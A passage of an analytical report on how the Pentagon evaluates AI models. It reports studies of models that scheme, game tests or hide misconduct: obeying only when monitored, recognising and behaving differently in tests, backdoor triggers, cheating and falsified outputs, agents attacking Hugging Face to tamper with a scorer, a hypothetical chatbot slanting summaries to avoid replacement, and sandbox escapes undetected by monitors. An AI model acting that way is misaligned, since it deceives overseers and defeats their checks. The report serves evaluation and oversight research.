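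The office also oversees fewer programs. GAO found that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, a drop of 92. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* puts the reduction at 99. Additions to the list might explain the difference. GAO also found that the cuts streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. Staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

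Even a fully staffed DOT&E might not have caught a misaligned chatbot. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. It now has fewer people to develop new methods, and it must still oversee the testing of ships and missiles.

### The argument over speed

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many barriers to AI adoption were overdue for removal, but they argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They see shortages in staff, computing power, data, evaluation and security approval, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot fix these by waiving rules. For example, if an office has too few engineers to run a test, a waiver can cancel the test but can't provide more engineers.

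Their main example is Maven, which identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the same evaluations. They found no later public figure and no independent way within the department to produce one. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but as of August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

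GAO's findings independently support what Chaudhry and Kane write about DOT&E. That support matters because Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with AI safety, and might be expected to want more testing. Chaudhry and Kane also argue that evaluation serves the department's own goals, since operators tend to avoid systems they don't trust, and a test they believe in can speed up adoption.

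The department wants to adopt new models quickly to keep up with rivals. If a rival's forces get each new model within a month and American forces wait a year, the Americans will always have weaker tools. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Language models can also speed up ordinary work. According to testimony reported by Military Times, nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce an exercise order in six weeks, a job that traditionally took a much larger staff six to nine months.

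Faster approval can reduce some risks. Staff without an approved chatbot may use an insecure one, as CDAO warned when it closed Task Force Lima. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because that model might fall behind. Having several models would also make it easier for an official to reject one, since the work could continue on another.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that some former senior officials thought the cuts to DOT&E could speed up fielding but risked losing critical independent oversight.

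Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and push out updates quickly. This approach relies on users noticing a model's faults. It is a good way to fix a chatbot that invents regulations, because someone will look one up and report the error, but it works badly for a model that reviews software, because users never see the flaws it leaves out.

Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up security approval while keeping capability evaluation a separate check that officials cannot relax. They want Congress to fund independent test centers, partly outside the Pentagon, to repeat tests on every new version of a model. The tests would cover accuracy compared with human analysts, hallucination, hidden instructions from attackers and how carefully operators check a model's output. The centers could also test a model's dispositions if that were added to their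 mandate.

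## Why performance tests can miss a misaligned model

The independent test centers that Kane and Chaudhry propose could run thousands of trials on every new model. A model that never misbehaved in them could still misbehave in real use if the trials didn't resemble real use or if the model could tell the difference. Officials would naturally take such a model to be safe, even though the number of trials matters less than these two conditions.

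### What a clean record shows

Suppose the office chatbot answers 3,000 test questions and misbehaves on none of them. As with the 300 shutdown commands in the earlier example, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. For n independent trials, the highest rate p that they cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

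which is about 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1 percent.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent may be too high for a system with many users. If half a million people each asked ten questions a day, as in the earlier example, that rate would mean 5,000 failures a day. Testers would need 15 million trials without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day.

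Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To learn more from a small test, they measured the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, which is often small but not zero, rather than recording only whether it did. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time.

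This method could help the department with rare faults that ordinary questions can trigger. But Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the 3/n bound depends on the same assumption. If all 3,000 questions are about travel claims and cafeteria menus, the bound applies only to questions like those.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers produce the 3,000 questions by inserting different names and dates into 30 templates. If the chatbot responds the same way to every question from a template, the questions amount to only about 30 trials, and the upper bound is close to 10 percent.

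### When misconduct depends on circumstances

Now suppose the chatbot is misaligned in one respect. When someone asks it to summarize the case for replacing it with another model, it sometimes leaves out the best evidence. Let q be the share of test cases that contain this situation and r the probability that the chatbot misbehaves in it. Each trial then has a probability of qr of producing the misconduct, and the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is

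1 − (1 − qr)^n.

If, for illustration, one test case in 10,000 contains the situation (q = 0.0001) and the chatbot misbehaves in half of such cases (r = 0.5), 3,000 trials have about a 14 percent chance of producing the misconduct at least once. Testers would need about 60,000 trials for a 95 percent chance. They would also have to notice that something was missing from the summary.

If the chatbot recognizes nine out of ten of these cases as tests and behaves well in them, it misbehaves in only 5 percent of the test cases that contain the situation. The chance of seeing the misconduct in 3,000 trials then falls to about 1.5 percent, and testers need about 600,000 trials to raise that chance to 95 percent.

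| Test cases | Share recognized as tests | Chance of seeing the misconduct in 3,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 contains the situation | None | 14% | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 contains the situation | Nine in ten | 1.5% | 600,000 |
| All contain the situation | None | Almost 100% | 5 |
| All contain the situation | Nine in ten | Almost 100% | 59 |

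Testers who guess the right situation need only 59 trials, even with a model that usually recognizes the test. Guessing the situation correctly therefore helps far more than running more trials. Alignment audits, which look for a model's dispositions directly, depend on such guesses.

The 3/n bound is also wrong when the chatbot can recognize tests. If 600,000 trials happened to produce no misconduct, testers would conclude that the failure rate was at most 0.0005 percent. But if the situation is as common in real use as in the tests, and the chatbot never mistakes real use for a test, the true rate is 0.005 percent, ten times the testers' upper bound. A chatbot that recognized every test case would show no misconduct however many trials the testers ran.

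A misaligned model can pass a test without being certain that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that the model's behavior need only depend on something correlated with testing, such as the structure of the prompts. This dependence might be strategic, or it might be an accident of training, as when a missile seeker works only against the backgrounds in its test images. Testers who see only the model's behavior in tests cannot tell which it is.

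### Whether models can tell tests from use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models which were which. The usual score for this task is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in Needham's experiment were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

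Li and colleagues improved the method and tried it on 12 models. They used 746 transcripts and chose up to five questions that worked well for each model, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or to grade it. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models. These experiments therefore partly measure sensitivity to writing style. The experiments also rely on the models to answer honestly when asked to spot a test.

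Models can easily recognize ordinary benchmarks as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A military benchmark of multiple-choice questions about regulations would probably be just as easy to recognize.

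Smaller models are worse at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models with downloadable weights and found that 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below the human score of 0.819 from Needham's experiment. On prompts that separated a test's format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance because they had mostly been recognizing what tests look like. This is only partly reassuring for a buyer, because a model that behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like a test will still get misleading scores.

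Testers cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. A simple mathematical rule applied to that activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

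Models can become more aware of tests without anyone training them to. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines a stage in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that rewarded solving problems and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3's output stated that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. OpenAI notes that this stage of training included no alignment tests. The share may have risen because learning how a task is graded helps a model get high scores.

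### Whether awareness changes behavior

Some models clearly change their behavior when they recognize a test, but the evidence is mixed. A model could recognize every test without behaving differently.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for scheming, found that o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that this belief affected how often it misbehaved. In a related experiment, Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to express awareness of a test. The model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

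*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test behavior reduced the bias in almost all of the models tried. A tester who announced the test would therefore have underestimated the bias.

Nayan and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they gave 35 open models harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18 percent of the plain requests, 13.2 percent of those with a note saying that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 percent of those with a note saying that the situation was real. Both notes may simply have made the models more careful.

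Other studies found small effects or none. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated awareness that it is being tested has limited effect on its behavior. It also cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 percent. Given these results, it is unreasonable to assume that every model behaves differently when tested. But results from 25 other models are weak evidence about the model the department is considering buying.

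A test team could check with little effort whether an AI software reviewer's scores depend on whether it expects a test. The team could give the reviewer the same 1,000 programs twice, once with a note that the results will decide whether the Defense Department buys it. If the reviewer finds more flaws with the note, its scores do depend on whether it expects a test. If the results are the same, the reviewer may be consistent, or it may have recognized the programs as a test both times.

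Heidari and colleagues write that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Conditional behavior that survives training

Researchers can build a model that behaves well until a certain cue appears in its input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of its training examples begin with an odd two-word phrase, and on those examples it learns to agree with the user. After training, it answers correctly until someone types the phrase. Testers who did not know the phrase would have to guess it, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word phrases.

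In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove this kind of behavior. They trained models to misbehave in response to a cue, then applied standard safety training, and the behavior persisted. The experiment showed that good behavior after safety training does not prove that the training worked. But these models were sabotaged on purpose, like the tampered software reviewer described earlier. Later researchers have asked whether conditional behavior can arise in more ordinary ways.

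In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. One-fifth were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and none was misaligned. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned, even though the training set contained only recipes.

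By the 3/n rule, 800 clean answers imply a failure rate of at most about 0.4 percent. The rate on the fishing question was more than 20 times that. This result doesn't contradict the rule, because the bound applied only to questions like the original eight, and a small change in subject was enough to put the fishing question outside that group.

The researchers also tried to correct misaligned models. Training the models to write insecure code had made them misbehave on many unrelated subjects, so the researchers trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The corrected models could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding examples. Likewise, the reprogramming that Directive 3000.09 relies on could stop a fault from appearing in tests without removing it from the model.

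*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) studied a model whose behavior depended on oversight. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, traits that they thought ordinary training might produce. The resulting model was disposed to help as many people as possible, to preserve its continued operation as a means to that end, and to treat rules as tools. It also had information about how oversight works. The researchers never showed it examples of scheming.

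The researchers then trained the model in three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that made it less helpful. As a sales agent, for example, it had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. The researchers rewarded good work and obedience to the rule. They monitored every training episode, and the model could discover this from a file. A model that always obeyed and one that obeyed only when monitored would therefore have earned the same reward.

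Before this training, the model obeyed the rules more often when monitored, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the job. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. At 95 points, the model obeyed at least 95 percent of the time when monitored and at most 5 percent of the time when not, so an evaluator who watched every trial would have seen it obey almost every time.

The experiment shows that ordinary rewards can strengthen an existing tendency to scheme, but not how often frontier models have that tendency. The researchers implanted the traits on purpose, and a comparison model without them showed no such behavior after the same training in two of the three jobs. The effect appeared fully in one other open model, partly in a second and not at all in a third family. It also did not carry over to a separate benchmark for self-preservation.

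In this experiment the model's behavior depended on whether it appeared to be monitored, and it showed almost no awareness of being in an evaluation. A more realistic test would not have exposed it if the test was still visibly monitored. Such a model might also behave well on GenAI.mil if there were visible signs that the department keeps records there. It would be more dangerous on a field unit's computer that was cut off from the network and visibly kept no logs.

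### Tests that resemble real use

One defense of the Pentagon's methods, supported by good evidence, is that operational testing is much harder for a model to recognize as a test than a laboratory benchmark, because it involves typical users and realistic work.

Williams and colleagues built a test from real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 percent of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ones. The researchers also used the method to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the true rate, but one was 21 times too low.

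The method can also work for agents, which search files and run programs. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the programs' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. A model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated session as real 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

The Pentagon could similarly replay past GenAI.mil conversations with every new model version, which would be a far more realistic test than a list of invented questions. It would need to protect sensitive information. The test teams that CDAO wanted inside pilot projects would make testing even more realistic.

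However, realism solves only part of the problem. In the chatbot example, suppose a more realistic test reduced the share of cases that the model recognized from nine in ten to one in ten. The chance of seeing the misconduct in 3,000 trials would rise from 1.5 percent to about 13 percent. It could not rise above 14 percent, however realistic the test, because the triggering situation would still appear in only one case in 10,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10 percent.

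Past conversations recorded during peacetime office work also contain few requests like those that staff would make in the first week of a major war. Operational testers try to fill this gap by staging a war, but a staged war can be easy for a language model to recognize because messages in military exercises often carry the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. A pilot may find the exercise convincing because the aircraft and the weather are real, but the model receives only the text.

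Tests of the most worrying situations are especially hard to disguise as real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant at work inside an AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ordinary tasks, the models could barely distinguish the imitation from real use. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still found them more test-like than real use.

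The task itself may make a model suspect a test, even if every file looks genuine. A model that has never had the chance to sabotage a safety project could reasonably be suspicious when that chance appears, as could a model suddenly given control of a missile battery.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by the four models they tested, and they regard this as initial evidence in favor of one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. But they acknowledge that a model inclined to sabotage might act only when it was highly confident of going unnoticed, or wait for some other trigger.

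### Models that would not hide

Another reply is that most misaligned models would not hide their misalignment. To hide it, a model must have goals beyond the current task, detect that it is being tested and adjust its behavior. Ordinary tests would catch a model with a simpler fault because it would misbehave during them.

Much of the misconduct that researchers have seen has not been very stealthy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test of hacking skills that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert.

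Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses Anthropic monitored. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue its own aims. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also cite a finding by Hopman and colleagues that unmodified frontier agents rarely scheme unless someone prompts them to.

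This evidence makes widespread scheming less likely and is a good reason to keep running ordinary tests. But even open misconduct can be too rare for a test to catch. If a model misbehaved in 0.01 percent of its responses, 3,000 trials would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one case.

Evidence about hidden misconduct is also limited. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations of scheming used at most a few dozen scenarios. Researchers can count only the misconduct they notice, so known cases will mostly involve models that hid it badly or did not hide it at all. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

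Testing also changes which misaligned models remain. Suppose 100 misaligned models reach the department over several years, and 10 of them would hide their misalignment during testing. If the tests catch 80 percent of the 90 that don't hide it and 5 percent of the 10 that do, about 18 of the first group and nine or ten of the second will pass. The tests would remove more than 70 of the 100 models, but those that hide their misalignment would make up about a third of the misaligned models the department went on to use, up from a tenth of those it tested.

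## What tests aimed at a model's goals can find

Testers can look for a bad disposition directly instead of waiting for it to appear in a performance test. They can audit a model for a hidden aim, give it chances to misbehave, read the reasoning it writes before acting, or examine its internal activity. Each method has exposed misconduct or deliberately planted aims, but some require access that vendors rarely give the Pentagon.

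*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident. An official deciding whether to accept a model mostly needs the audit. But if civilians already use the model, its monitoring and incident records may also be informative.

### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an aim that researchers had planted in a model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented faults in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the faults and to conceal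 this aim.

The model began adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited faults it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than a list of separate tricks.

Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and its training data, and all three found the aim. Their techniques included searching the training documents, trying unusual prompts and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

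This is good evidence that access helps, but one failed team is a small sample. Training data may also be less useful outside this experiment, because the planted documents came close to describing the aim. If a disposition arose by accident, there might be no training document that mentions it. The teams also knew that the model had a hidden aim, whereas a defense tester would not know whether one existed.

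Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for auditors, *AuditBench*. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as secret loyalty to a country, and the models do not disclose it when asked. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that use other models to generate a wide variety of prompts, and these tools require no access to the weights. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent much.

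*AuditBench* is therefore more encouraging than the earlier experiment for a buyer who has only the running model. But the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples, and extra training against confessing made audits harder still. Nobody knows which of these models a naturally misaligned one would resemble.

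An auditor examining the misaligned software reviewer from the earlier examples would first collect odd results and look for what they have in common. If several missed flaws were in monitoring software, the auditor might suspect that the reviewer treats such software differently. To test this, the auditor would put the same 20 flaws into two sets of programs, one for payroll and one for monitoring, and keep everything else as similar as possible.

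If the reviewer finds both copies of ten flaws but only the payroll copy of the other ten, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the type of software made no difference, a flaw found in only one copy would be equally likely to be found in either, and the probability that all ten would favor payroll is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 percent. But an auditor who compared 50 types of software this way would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing such a result for at least one of them by luck, so the auditor should repeat the test with new flaws before reporting the result.

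### Offering a chance to misbehave

In a scenario test, testers give a model an ordinary job in which misconduct would be useful. For example, they might set up a repair job in which an agent can alter a program's tests more easily than it can fix the fault. They do not tell the agent to cheat, and they record what it does. Testers need only a running model, the tools it would use and a reliable way to recognize misconduct.

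The security startup Gray Swan publishes a record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

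The 20 models differ greatly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for the Claude and Grok models.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
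| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer choosing between two models could reasonably use such a table, since small details of the test are unlikely to explain a gap between 1 and 50 percent. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

The average can hide a serious problem, though. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average of 0.8 percent. If that scenario resembled the Pentagon's intended use, 20 percent would be the more useful figure. A rate may also be low partly because the model recognized that it was being tested.

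Testers should not rely on a model's own account of its conduct. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that cheating can also invalidate a capability test, because a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. Checking for cheating therefore also shows whether the model's scores are genuine.

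### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many frontier models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in words, before they answer or act. If the software reviewer wrote "this flaw is in a monitoring program, so I will leave it out", that sentence would reveal more about its goals than many counts of missed flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that a chain of thought often corresponds meaningfully to a model's high-level reasoning but may not fully reflect its internal computation.

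Developers usually have another AI model read a model's written reasoning, because there is too much for people to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations, in 24 environments, of how well this works. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most of the models tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A buyer could therefore choose a smaller model that reasons for longer. It could match a larger model's ability while revealing more of its reasoning, but it would cost more to run.

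An incident in July 2026 shows how much written reasoning can reveal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning.

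About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to their written reasoning, their most common motive for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Without the written reasoning, the investigators could only have guessed at the attack's purpose.

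The agents also deliberately falsified command outputs in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, although the cases that the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. This was a change from the cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the attack. It includes 25 cases of agents both exceeding their authority and deceiving someone, but none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

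A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of evidence about its goals. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes pre-release tests of frontier models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

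AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. A model that can do this could perhaps also plan a simple deception without leaving a written trace, although deception may require a different kind of reasoning from mathematics.

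Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they had trouble keeping it out over tens of thousands of words. The study does not show how often models do this without being told to.

AISI also told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 percent of attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

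The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If the model made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped undetected in about 0.36 × 0.45, or 16 percent, of all runs. AISI was measuring the model's ability to escape, so it used a pre-release version with safeguards turned off and told it to escape. The result provides little evidence about whether the model would try to escape without instructions. It suggests that monitoring only a model's actions is a weak substitute for monitoring its reasoning as well.

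### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can try to detect deception in these numbers even when the written text contains no sign of it. A common tool is a probe, which calculates a score

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations and the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b come from examples. To build a probe for the software reviewer, engineers would record its activations in two sets of cases: those where it reported a flaw it had recognized, and those where it left one out. They would choose the values that best separated the two sets and then try the probe on cases it had not seen before.

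Building the probe requires examples of concealment, which may be hard to get for a disposition that nobody has found. Engineers could instead train a copy of the model to conceal flaws and build the probe from the copy's activations. But these might differ from the activations of a model that had accidentally learned to conceal flaws.

Researchers can also search a model's activity without knowing what they will find, as some of the teams did in the chocolate experiment. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include detecting misaligned thoughts that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

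One reason for the change is that monitoring written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind in 2025.

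False alarms are also a problem when misconduct is rare. In the earlier example, half a million people asked ten questions each day, and the model misbehaved 50 times. Suppose a probe catches 90 percent of the misconduct and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other answers. Each day it would raise 45 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. An auditor has an easier job, because they can plan an experiment in which half the cases contain an opportunity for misconduct.

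### A bad act and a lasting goal

A test may show that a model did something bad without showing that it has a lasting goal. Suppose the office chatbot from the earlier example writes a summary that omits the best evidence for replacing it. It might be careless with long documents, it might have learned in training to soften criticism, or it might aim to stay in use. All three causes would produce the same bad summary, but they would lead to different behavior in other tests.

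| Explanation | Leaves out evidence against other products? | Leaves out evidence for keeping the chatbot? | Tries other ways to stay in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | No |
| A habit of softening criticism | Yes | No | No |
| An aim of staying in use | No | No | Yes |

One bad summary cannot establish that the chatbot has a lasting goal, so testers could ask for summaries of the cases against several other products, then offer it a quite different way to protect its position, such as editing the list of models that a committee will consider. If it pursues the same outcome by different means, and does so when nothing in the task rewards it, a lasting goal becomes a much better explanation.

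The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case because the agents worked toward one outcome for days and tried many methods, which suggests they had a goal, but that goal seems to have been to pass the test, and the test itself may have encouraged their conduct. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong note that agents in ExploitGym were told to hack, and that the investigators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to break into by the intended method.

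Investigators could have learned more by giving the same model only solvable tasks, or tasks unrelated to hacking, to see whether it still cheated. But OpenAI had deactivated the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity, so METR could not run it. The agents also did not all behave alike; one concluded that the activity on the message board was malicious and decided to stay out of it.

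*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that the same models can cheat rarely or almost always, depending on what they have seen. The 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

The effect lasted beyond the first task. When agents received a new problem and an empty record, 70 percent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had earlier seen an empty record. This resembles a temporary goal, but it came from the agents' recent experience rather than further training. A tester who ran each agent alone might conclude that the model was honest and badly misjudge how it would behave in a large group, such as the 100,000 agents that personnel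 have created on GenAI.mil.

Cheating in training can sometimes lead to a broader tendency to misbehave. InternetUA describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. An official who hears that a model cheated should therefore ask whether it learned to cheat in training or was responding to an unusual task.

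METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what "motives" led to the misconduct and how training and deployment produced those motives. A buyer could use the answers to judge whether the same misconduct is likely in a different job.

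### What a military tester could run

The Pentagon normally receives a running model, the vendor's test scores and documents for the security approval. For a closed model, the vendor usually keeps control of the weights and training data. Vendors often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

| Method | Minimum access | Does the Pentagon normally have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Running model with its tools | Yes |
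| Audit by prompts alone | Running model | Yes |
| Audit with training data and weights | The laboratory's records and the model itself | No, for closed models |
| Reading written reasoning | The full, unedited text | Often only a summary |
| Reading internal activity | Weights, or measurements by the vendor | Only for models with downloadable weights |

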